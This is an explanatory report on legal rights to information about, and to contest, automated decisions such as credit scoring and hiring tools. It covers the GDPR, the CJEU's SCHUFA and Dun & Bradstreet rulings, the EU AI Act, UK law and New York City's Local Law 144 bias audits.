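# The right to know about an automated decision and the right to contest it

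## What the two rights are, and how an objection could reach the system

Banks, welfare offices, employers and online platforms use software to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, whose benefit stops and which applicant reaches an interview. An automated decision is one that software makes by itself or shapes so heavily that the person who signs it adds little. Two rights may protect the people affected. The right to know covers any entitlement to information about such a decision, including notice that software was involved, reasons for the individual result, access to one's own data or a public register of systems. The right to contest is an entitlement to object to the decision and have someone with the power to change it look at it again. Legislators often grant the two rights separately, to different people and through different offices.

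An invented case shows the difference. Marta, a self-employed electrician, asks her bank for a €15,000 loan to buy a van. The bank's software estimates how likely she is to repay, the estimate falls below the bank's cut-off, and she receives a refusal the same afternoon. The refusal rests on a mistake in the bank's records. Two years ago Marta moved a €6,000 loan to a new lender, but the records still list the old loan as open, so she appears to owe the money twice.

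If Marta has only a right to know, she can find out that software scored her, that her debts counted most, and (if the right covers her own data) that the bank lists a loan she no longer has. She can write to the bank about it, but nobody there has to answer. If she has only a right to contest, an employee who can grant the loan must take a fresh look at her application. But she doesn't know what went wrong, so she may well send payslips to prove her income when the bank never doubted it.

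Lawyers and computer scientists use the related terms loosely, so this report defines them. Notice means telling people that an automated system was or will be used, as in "software assessed your application". An explanation tells a person why the system reached its result in their case, and "your debts are too high for your income" is the beginning of one. An appeal asks someone to review a decision and replace it. A complaint reports bad treatment to the organisation, a regulator or an ombudsman, and it can succeed without changing the decision. An ombudsman is an independent office that investigates complaints about public bodies or firms and can usually recommend a remedy but not order one. Override is the power of a human official to replace the system's result. An "appeal" to someone without that power is closer to a complaint. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues,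 2025), an interview study with 14 experts on AI regulation and design, also separates challenges in court from those outside it, and individual challenges from collective ones.

A person may have both rights, only one, or neither. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires disclosure but gives rejected candidates no appeal. Parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal were in roughly the opposite position, since they could appeal but were not given the reasons. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms in the European Union owe their users both reasons and an appeal. Other people have neither right. A job applicant ranked 900th by an automated tool in a city with no disclosure law never learns of the ranking, so there is no complaint for anyone to study.

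### From a wrong decision to a corrected system

Even if Marta gets her loan, the bank's records may still double-count the debts of everyone else who changed lender. An error that recurs because of the rule, the data or the model, rather than one clerk or one file, is a systematic failure. Fixing it takes a model correction, which is a change to the rule, data, threshold or trained model that prevents the same error in later cases. For Marta's objection to lead to a model correction, she has to learn of the decision, suspect an error and object. Someone able to change the result then has to review the case, and the bank has to record the outcome, notice a pattern and change the system.

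People often never object to an automated decision because they never learn that software was involved. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, the lawyer Lilian Edwards and the technology-policy researcher Michael Veale list the difficulty of knowing when or how a decision is being made among the practical weaknesses of European explanation rights. The US Supreme Court, in a passage quoted in Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, treats notice that lets people present their objections as an elementary requirement of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. People also need to know that they may contest the decision. A 2021 model of the appeal procedure by Lyons and colleagues, described in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), lists notice of the decision separately from notice that one may contest it. People who receive neither do not go to court, which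 probably explains why not knowing the reason was the main obstacle in only 7 percent of the 168 legal cases over algorithmic decisions surveyed in Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026).

Then the person has to suspect an error, which depends heavily on the kind of information they receive. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) observe that developers and the organisations using a model have to show that it is reliable overall, while the person affected by a decision has to spot a mistake in it. The usual aid for lay people is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have produced a different result. Marta's might read, "With €5,000 less debt, you would have received the loan." She would probably take that as advice to pay something off. Researchers call this recourse, a way to change a future decision, whereas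 contesting aims to change a past one. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient tool for finding errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test a limited number of their own variations on the model. Marta could then enter her real debts and see the refusal change to an approval.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) state the problem more exactly in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Let x be an applicant's true characteristics, p(x) the real probability that someone with those characteristics repays, and τ the bank's chosen cut-off. By its own standards, the bank should lend when p(x) > τ. But it has only a model's estimate of p and a record of x, and either can be wrong. Even a perfect p(x) is only a probability, so the bank will also refuse some people who would have repaid. By the same standards, it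 should therefore reverse a refusal if there is proof that the record is wrong and that the right data would change the result, if equally well-supported models disagree about the applicant, or if an overlooked fact outweighs the score.

Standard explanation tools provide none of these. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a tool reports that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chances. She rightly finds this absurd, but it proves only that the model is wrong somewhere among cases like hers. The refusal she received may still be correct.

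People who suspect a problem with a decision may still not object to it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes that contesting takes legal, technical and organisational resources which many of those affected lack. In Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that serve older Americans, few people appeal, although most appeals succeed. Those who reach a court then need proof, and *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that barriers to evidence frequently decide whether a claim can proceed. To get around this, *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* proposes that the operator should have to show that the decision was fair, instead of the person having to show that it was unfair.

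A review can be a formality. In Australia's aged care assessments, a reviewer cannot overrule the algorithm. Where reviewers can override a result, they may be afraid to do so. The legal scholar Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, describes the dilemma of an official who checks a system that usually outperforms people. The official can confirm the system's result without having to justify it, but to depart from it must be ready to explain to the organisation why a normally reliable machine failed in this one case. Sarra expects such officials to confirm the result every time. That prediction seems too strong, but the incentive is real.

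If Marta wins, someone still has to write down why. Many of the disputes examined in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* ended in settlement or some other resolution before trial, and a settlement need not contain any finding about the system. Some organisations admit an error without correcting it, as in Stewart's example of a credit bureau that leaves the record unchanged.

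Only someone who can compare cases can see a pattern. Marta sees one file, and the employee who corrects it may see a dozen that month and treat each error as a slip. In Lawfare's account, a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors. That is surely true, but *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* adds that individual challenges remain isolated unless somebody keeps shared records of harm and applies the lessons of one case to the next. Regulators can sometimes compare cases. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup over hiring software that filtered out applicants over 55. Its complaint described a rejected applicant who applied again with the same details and a more recent birth date, and was offered an interview. One person could thus detect the filter, but finding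 out how many others it had turned away required comparing results across applicants. Uber drivers in Europe made some progress toward such a comparison by complaining collectively.

Finally, the organisation has to change the system, but it may prefer to keep settling individual cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised automated debts against welfare recipients, continued while people were winning appeals against it. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) therefore asks for remedies that fix both outcomes and rules.

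### Why some would keep the rights apart

Disclosure is also for people other than the applicant the bank turned down. Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a decision from justifying a system, which concerns whether anyone should use this model on this population at all. Experts answer that question with validation tests, audits and monitoring, and ordinary people are entitled to assurance that the experts have done so. Marta could not judge the bank's error rates and does not need to, but an auditor or a journalist could, even though neither can appeal. On this view, a legislator who treats disclosure only as a step towards individual appeals will write it for the wrong audience, and the information that would expose a systematic failure will stay inside the bank.

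Edwards and Veale argue that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while the harm typically comes from how a system classifies groups. They would put more effort into building better systems from the start and giving regulators and campaign groups the power to examine whole systems.

A fresh review can also work without an explanation. Edwards and Veale recall Mario Costeja González, the Spaniard whose case against Google established the European "right to be forgotten". He wanted Google to remove a link to a newspaper notice about a debt he had long since paid. He apparently had no interest in why the search engine ranked the notice so high. Marta's case is similar in that a careful employee with her current loan statements would find the error without knowing anything about the model.

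Another, less familiar reason to separate the two rights is technical. Tools that explain a complex model usually fit a simpler one around the person's case, and the simpler model leaves out unusual cases. The people who find their result strange enough to ask about it may well be those unusual cases, though Edwards and Veale admit that nobody had tested whether the two groups overlap. If they do, explanations will be worst for the people who most want them, and a review that starts again from the documents would serve them better. Where explaining every decision is not feasible, Abiri accepts substitutes: published principles for the system as a whole, short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and a predictable second look.

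More worryingly, a duty to explain could take the place of a remedy, because an organisation that has sent its reasons can say that it has done its duty. Edwards and Veale call this the "transparency fallacy", and they argue from the history of online consent. Privacy law relied on people to read policies before agreeing to them, but people clicked without reading, and the click then legitimised whatever the company did with their data. Explanations could fail in the same way, because most individuals lack the time, money and expertise to use them. Edwards and Veale (2018) later called the danger an "illusion of remedy" in *Enslaving the Algorithm*.

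### Why others would join them

The worry that reasons without a remedy change nothing can also support the opposite conclusion, that the reasons should come with a remedy. Stewart imagines a person who is told that her risk score was 0.73. She now understands the decision but still cannot verify the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it.

The law professors Kaminski and Urban (2021) make the general case for an individual right to contest automated decisions, modeled on due process, in *The Right to Contest AI*. American proposals at the time tended to concentrate on regulating whole systems in advance, and Kaminski and Urban wanted this right in addition to such regulation. The right would include notice, explanation, human review and a way to correct wrong results.

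They also sort the existing procedures for contesting a decision by two distinctions, which show how much room a legislator has. A contestation rule fixes the details in advance, for example that Marta has 30 days to object and the bank has 14 to answer. A contestation standard says only that she may contest the decision and leaves the details to whoever applies it later. Either kind may give her only a procedure, or the law may also set substantive grounds on which she should win, for instance that a lender may not count a debt she has repaid. The resulting four types link the right to contest to the right to know to very different degrees. Under a purely procedural standard, the bank will often decide whether Marta sees any reasons. A substantive rule about repaid debts nearly forces the law to grant both rights, since she cannot show that the bank counted such a debt until she learns what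 it counted.

It is an old point in welfare law that people who appeal without knowing the reasons for a decision have to guess. Pickering's *Give Them a Reason They Can Understand* (2016) studies the notices Rhode Island sent to people it refused Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. It begins with a passage on claimants who do not know the specific grounds. They are "reduced to guessing" what evidence to submit, and must answer every possible argument at the risk of missing the one that counts. Sarra makes the same point from Roman procedure, in which the parties used the *litis contestatio* to fix, before witnesses, exactly what the judge had to decide. Nobody can fix the terms of a dispute while the other side's reasons are secret, and without those reasons the right to contest shrinks to a "mere faculty to complain". Edwards and Veale themselves concede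 that some form of explanation is often essential to a challenge before a court or an ombudsman.

Most of the experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed saw each right as necessary for the other to be effective, but the researchers found some of these experts through their own networks, which may partly explain the agreement. Among the cases in Stewart that had ended, the people affected got a favourable outcome in 101 of 109 where they had some access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of 11 where they had none. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach a court. Stewart also coded every case alone and, when in doubt, counted people as having partial access if they could state specific, testable claims, which must have moved some of the stronger cases into the group with access.

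Six of the 168 cases concerned online platforms, and in all six the people suing had full access to evidence about the algorithm. They lost all six because Section 230, an American statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, left them with no legal claim that the evidence could support.

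## European law: explanation and contest in separate articles

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its rules on information are in Articles 13 to 15, and those on contesting automated decisions are in Article 22. Both sets of rules bind the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data. In Marta's case, that is the bank.

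The bank must inform Marta, without being asked, when it collects data from her (Article 13) or gets data about her elsewhere, for instance from a credit agency (Article 14). Article 15 lets her ask at any time what data the bank holds about her and obtain a copy. All three articles also require the bank to disclose any automated decision-making that Article 22 covers. The bank must, "at least in those cases", give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences for her.

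Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects for a person or affect them about as seriously. Organisations may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Marta must at least be able to have a human intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as it might for a tax or welfare office, that law must itself set out the safeguards.

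Marta's rights therefore depend largely on the word "solely". Because software alone refused her loan, she can insist that an employee review it. If an employee had studied her application and then refused it with the score on the screen, Article 22 would not apply and she would have no right to contest the decision. She would also have no firm claim to an explanation of the logic, which the bank must give only for Article 22 decisions. She could still access her data, find the old loan in the bank's records and have it corrected, but the bank would not have to reconsider the refusal.

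### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

None of these four articles contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding. According to the recital, people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision reached and to challenge it. In 2016 the researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", and the press took up the phrase. A year later Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that it would not.

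They first distinguished two kinds of explanation. One describes how a system works in general, such as the kinds of data a credit scoring system uses and what lenders do with the score. The other gives the reasons for one decision, such as which of Marta's data counted and how much. The notices required by Articles 13 and 14 typically come before a decision, when only the general description is possible because there are no individual reasons yet.

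Wachter and colleagues considered two other possible sources of a right to an explanation after the decision. Recital 71 describes such a right, but it is not binding, and Article 22 lists the recital's other safeguards without this one. An earlier draft of the law had included it, which suggested to them that the legislators left it out on purpose. Article 15 applies after a decision, but they thought it covered only the general workings of the system, judging by how courts and governments had applied the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. People would thus have a limited "right to be informed".

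Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, answered later in 2017 that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. The information has to be meaningful to the person concerned, who presumably has no technical training. They proposed to test it by what it lets her do. At a minimum, it should help her understand the decision well enough to use her other rights, for example to judge whether she has a discrimination claim. On this view, if an explanation passes the test, it matters little whether it describes the system or the single decision, or when it arrives. They deliberately left the method open so that the law would not rule out complex models that someone could usefully explain in another way.

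The disagreement was about how much weight to give the text's history and how much to give its purpose. The drafting history better supported Wachter and colleagues. It was odd, though, that under their reading a person could contest a decision without having any right to the reasons for it.

The two sides also differed over the word "solely". Wachter and colleagues suggested that even trivial human involvement might take a decision outside Article 22. Selbst and Powles objected that this would make the provisions nearly purposeless. They pointed to draft guidelines from the European data protection authorities, under which a token gesture does not count and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The test is sensible, but it does not deal with Sarra's official, who has the authority and still confirms the system's result every time.

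### SCHUFA: when a credit score is itself a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has final authority on the meaning of EU law, first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023. In that case, a lender had refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her credit score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

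The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she took the commissioner to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden saw that SCHUFA's argument would leave her unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic because it decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court asked whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

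The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, holds that Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges found the word "decision" broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation, and the calculation was plainly automated. The effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The agency that calculates a score is therefore taking the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on that score.

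Before the ruling, a bank employee who read the score and signed the refusal might have taken the whole matter outside Article 22. Now the agency's scoring remains covered as long as the employee usually follows the score. The CJEU also settled whether Article 22 prohibits the decisions it covers or only lets people object to them, an ambiguity that Wachter and colleagues had noticed. The court held that it is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

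SCHUFA now needed one of the three exceptions, and the only German statute that might provide one regulated the use of scores, not their calculation. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether that statute was enough, and warned that SCHUFA would be breaking the law if it was not. The CJEU also did not say how much a lender must rely on a score before it draws "strongly" on it. A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off clearly does, but the answer is less clear for a lender that treats the score as one of five factors.

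The remedy is also incomplete. If the score is the decision, the person contests it with the agency, which can recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan. OQ could get her score corrected and still depend on the lender's willingness to reconsider, unless the lender's own refusal also falls under Article 22. SCHUFA told the Court of Justice that it had already erased the disputed score, and the court ruled five years after OQ's complaint.

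### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: an explanation in order to contest

In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. The only real explanation it had given of the score was that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

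CK then had to seek enforcement of the ruling from the City of Vienna. The city rejected her request on the ground that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the judgment. When she challenged the city's decision, the Vienna administrative court noticed that the information she had received described her credit standing as very good, while the profile behind the original refusal marked her as unable to pay €10 a month.

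The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor in her case and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to supply the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

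In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" but did not adopt this list. The customer may demand to know the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The court held that, for solely automated decisions, the main purpose of the information in Article 15 of the GDPR is to let people use their rights under Article 22, and that someone who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively express a view or contest the outcome. This is close to the test that Selbst and Powles had proposed eight years earlier.

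Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step satisfies the duty, because an ordinary person could not follow either. A system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The court gave contesting as the reason for the right, but its example is the kind of explanation that Huang and Grote consider inefficient for finding errors.

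The CJEU treated the accuracy of personal data separately from the explanation, and a customer checks it through the ordinary right to see her data. That may well be enough for someone like Marta, whose problem is a loan listed twice. CK's problem was different, because the agency's account contradicted the result. The CJEU held that if the Vienna court confirmed the contradiction, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it arose.

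In the same ruling, the CJEU found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it denied access, as a rule, whenever access would reveal a business secret. The customer still has no automatic right to see the secret. A company that wants to withhold something must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see.

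### Whether people can rely on the explanation

Some critics who wanted a right to explanation doubt that the one in this ruling helps people contest decisions. Metikoš (2025) makes the most direct attack in *A Procedural Sedative*. He argues that the organisation that took the decision also writes the explanation, and has good reason to choose one that calms the person down. For complex models it will have several to choose from, because explanation techniques can give contradictory accounts of the same model, a problem known as the Rashomon effect. An outsider without the formula or the training data has little chance of telling whether the chosen explanation is accurate. In his view, people now have a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. His criticism applies Edwards and Veale's worry about the "transparency fallacy" to a court judgment.

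In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) argues on technical grounds that fully automated decisions should be limited to models that people can interpret directly. With a simple model, such as a decision tree, a lender can trace how income and credit history led to a refusal. Explanations of complex models are only approximations, and they tend to get worse as the model gets more complex. Douglas considers them too unreliable for identifying or overturning an unfair decision. Metikoš also wants directly interpretable models wherever the stakes are high.

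In *Right to explanation*, the legal scholar Tristan Radtke reads the judgment more favourably. Radtke stresses that publishing an algorithm would not make a decision understandable to the person it affects. Counterfactuals, or even limited access to the decision-making tool, could do that better. Where someone does need the algorithm to assess the company's account, a national court can weigh whether to disclose it and, if necessary, examine it without showing it to the other side. On this reading, the ruling still allows for technical information and leaves the judge to decide when it matters.

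Metikoš seems to overstate one point, because the ruling refers to the procedure and principles "actually applied", so an invented or misleading account would breach the duty. His stronger point is that the customer cannot discover such a breach on her own. CK noticed only because the account she received so obviously conflicted with the refusal. A plausible but wrong explanation would have raised no suspicion, and the ruling does not entitle her to the expert's comparison with other scores, which might have exposed the error.

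Metikoš also expects companies to use the weighing of trade secrets to cause delay, since authorities and courts are already overloaded. CK's case gives this some support, although it began before the new procedure existed. She won in October 2019, and in February 2025 the case went back to the court in Vienna to determine what she should receive. Neither ruling gives much detail about what contesting a decision must involve, and Radtke lists the nature and requirements of the right to contest among the open questions.

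### The AI Act: explanation from the user, complaint to an authority

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates how companies build and use AI systems, with stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Two articles near the end of the Act give rights to individuals.

Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation of a decision from the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. The decision must rest on the output of a system listed in Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

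Article 86 of the AI Act omits the word "solely", so it can cover decisions in which a human took a real part. Radtke sees no significant difference in scope between the AI Act and the GDPR and concludes that Article 86 adds rather little to the GDPR, since it applies only where other EU law does not already grant the right. That seems right for scores like SCHUFA's but too hasty for an applicant whose file an employee properly considered alongside a machine's ranking. She has no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR but may have one under Article 86.

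The AI Act requires the deployer to explain the decision to her but not to reconsider it. She may be able to challenge it under other laws, such as discrimination law, or, for a public benefit, through the ordinary administrative appeal.

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national office that polices products. The complainant need not be personally affected. The authority must consider the complaint in its supervision but need not decide the complainant's own case. A complainant under the GDPR is in a stronger position, because the CJEU held in SCHUFA that courts can fully review a data protection authority's decision on a complaint. OQ's case reached the CJEU through such a court challenge.

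BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, tries to connect the two articles. People would first request an explanation and then, if it suggested a breach, complain to the authority. An explanation such as "your income was too low" would not reveal that the deployer had skipped human oversight or used badly validated data, so BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines under which explanations would help people recognise such breaches. It also wants deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly whenever they refuse an explanation. Even if the EU adopted all of these proposals, they would improve complaints but would not create a right of appeal.

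A complaint may still set off an inquiry into the whole system, which an appeal cannot do. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, strengthens this possibility for some systems. The European Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group, as well as systems built into very large online platforms. It may act on its own initiative or after an Article 85 complaint. It can demand documents, inspect premises, order a company to explain its system, and impose fines, and it must publish its decisions on breaches. It can largely choose which complaints to take up, but it must answer a formal request from a national authority within four months.

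The omnibus also postponed the duties for Annex III systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. An independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The amending regulation does not change the wording of Articles 85 and 86. Both belong to a part of the Act with the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading both already apply. A deployer might argue that a right tied to high-risk systems has no effect until the rules for those systems apply. The text of Article 86 weighs against that argument because it refers to a list that already exists, but a court would have to settle the point.

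Even on the literal reading, the right is hard to use before December 2027. Article 26(11) of the Act will require deployers to inform people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. That duty has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. Until it ends, people can request an explanation under the AI Act, but the Act does not require anyone to tell them that such a system was used in a decision about them. Complainants may also struggle to find a working authority, since the European Parliament and Council gave the late set-up of national supervision as one reason for the delay.

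The omnibus of July 2026 does not amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR separately, also in November 2025. That proposal would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would help lenders. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The proposal would also let controllers refuse access requests under Article 15, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A request made to contest an automated decision should not count as abuse, because contesting one is itself a GDPR right, but a request made to prepare an employment law claim might. Until Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, Articles 15 and 22 apply as described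 above.

### One list in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. The new rules drop the general prohibition, so a British lender may let software decide without relying on one of the three exceptions. Tighter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

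In return, Article 22C lists the safeguards for every significant, solely automated decision in one place. The controller must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK statute now connects information with contest in its text, whereas the EU needed the Dun & Bradstreet ruling to connect them. Other EU laws connect the two for particular groups. For example, the Digital Services Act does so for users of online platforms, and the Platform Work Directive does so for people who work through apps.

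The safeguards on the UK list still apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Article 22A defines these as decisions with no "meaningful human involvement", and a controller judging whether its staff meet that standard must consider how far the decision came from profiling. Under Article 22D, ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, and so widen or narrow the group of people who have any of the four safeguards. The list also requires less than the CJEU does on one point, since "information about" the decision could mean the reasons for it or little more than the fact that software took it.

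## New York City's hiring law: disclosure without an appeal

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021, goes little further than that minimum. Since July 2023, it has required employers to tell job candidates when certain kinds of software will screen them. It does not require anyone to explain a rejection or to look at the application again if the candidate objects. The law was the first anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, the law was meant to push employers towards fairer tools by letting candidates use the published audits to avoid biased ones.

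### What employers must disclose

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give candidates a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially" narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If two employers use the same CV-scoring software, one that makes the score 60 percent of a candidate's mark has to comply, but one that weighs the score and an interview equally does not. A candidate cannot see which kind of employer they are applying to.

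An employer with a covered tool needs a bias audit no more than a year old, from an auditor with no role in the tool and no financial interest in it or its users. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. It can give this notice on its careers page or in the job advertisement, without writing to candidates directly. Candidates can ask in writing what type of data the tool uses and where the data comes from, if this information is not already on the website.

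All of this comes before the decision, so none of it can explain the result. The notice must include instructions for requesting "an alternative selection process", but the city's rules don't require employers to provide one. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nonetheless describes this as a right to "opt out". Rejected candidates can still sue under discrimination law, but Local Law 144 gives them no information about their own case to support a claim.

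### The impact ratio

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In an example from the city's rules, the tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent). White applicants had the highest rate of any racial or ethnic group, so the ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 / 51.7, or 0.84. If a tool only scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of all candidates.

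Under a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. The tool in the example passes narrowly. The auditor must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race, some of which may include very few people. The example includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven. Their ratio is 0.79, measured against white men, the combination with the highest selection rate. If the tool had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as they justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate. In the audits collected for *Null Compliance*, a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

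Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The employer would have to publish that number, but the law would not stop it from using the tool.

The ratio also does little to help someone contest a rejection. If the tool in the first example had selected Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants, about 202 would have advanced instead of 170. Even if bias caused the whole gap, the audit could not identify which 32 of the 220 rejected Black applicants would otherwise have gotten an interview.

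Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, makes the same objection and proposes a fix. The auditor scores each candidate again with race, sex, age and their close substitutes set to the values of the favoured group, and flags every decision that changes. On two public datasets, neither about hiring, checking the 5 percent of decisions with the largest changes in score found 55 percent of the harmed people, while choosing whom to check by group membership found 6 percent. The comparison favours the method, since Barach counts people as harmed exactly when the same re-scoring would reverse their result. Still, a human reviewer could work through a list of suspect decisions, which Local Law 144 does not require.

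### What 155 students could find

*Null Compliance* examines how much of the required information a job seeker could find. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 trained students searched the employers' websites and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct errors.

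The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers e-mailed after an application. The sample also leans towards professional work. But the students were trained searchers who knew what they were looking for, and they often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages.

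The low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may use no such software or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to, which the researchers call "null compliance". When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said that the law did not apply. One company said that it used such tools elsewhere but had decided against using them for jobs in New York. That may be the clearest change in behaviour the study found, although it did not correct the tool.

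Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But *Null Compliance* reports that some auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer in the wider data had taken down a report with two results below 0.8. Selective publication seems the most likely explanation for the difference, because employers have a strong reason to hide a bad result. The researchers put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case in which the employer's own audit served as evidence could cost far more.

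Publication was still uncommon a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they knew to be public by early November 2024 and found 44 reports.

### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints under the law in that period, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general hotline, about a hiring tool. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, though the percentage is rough because staff made only 12 calls, according to the same blog post. The consultants Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*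 that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

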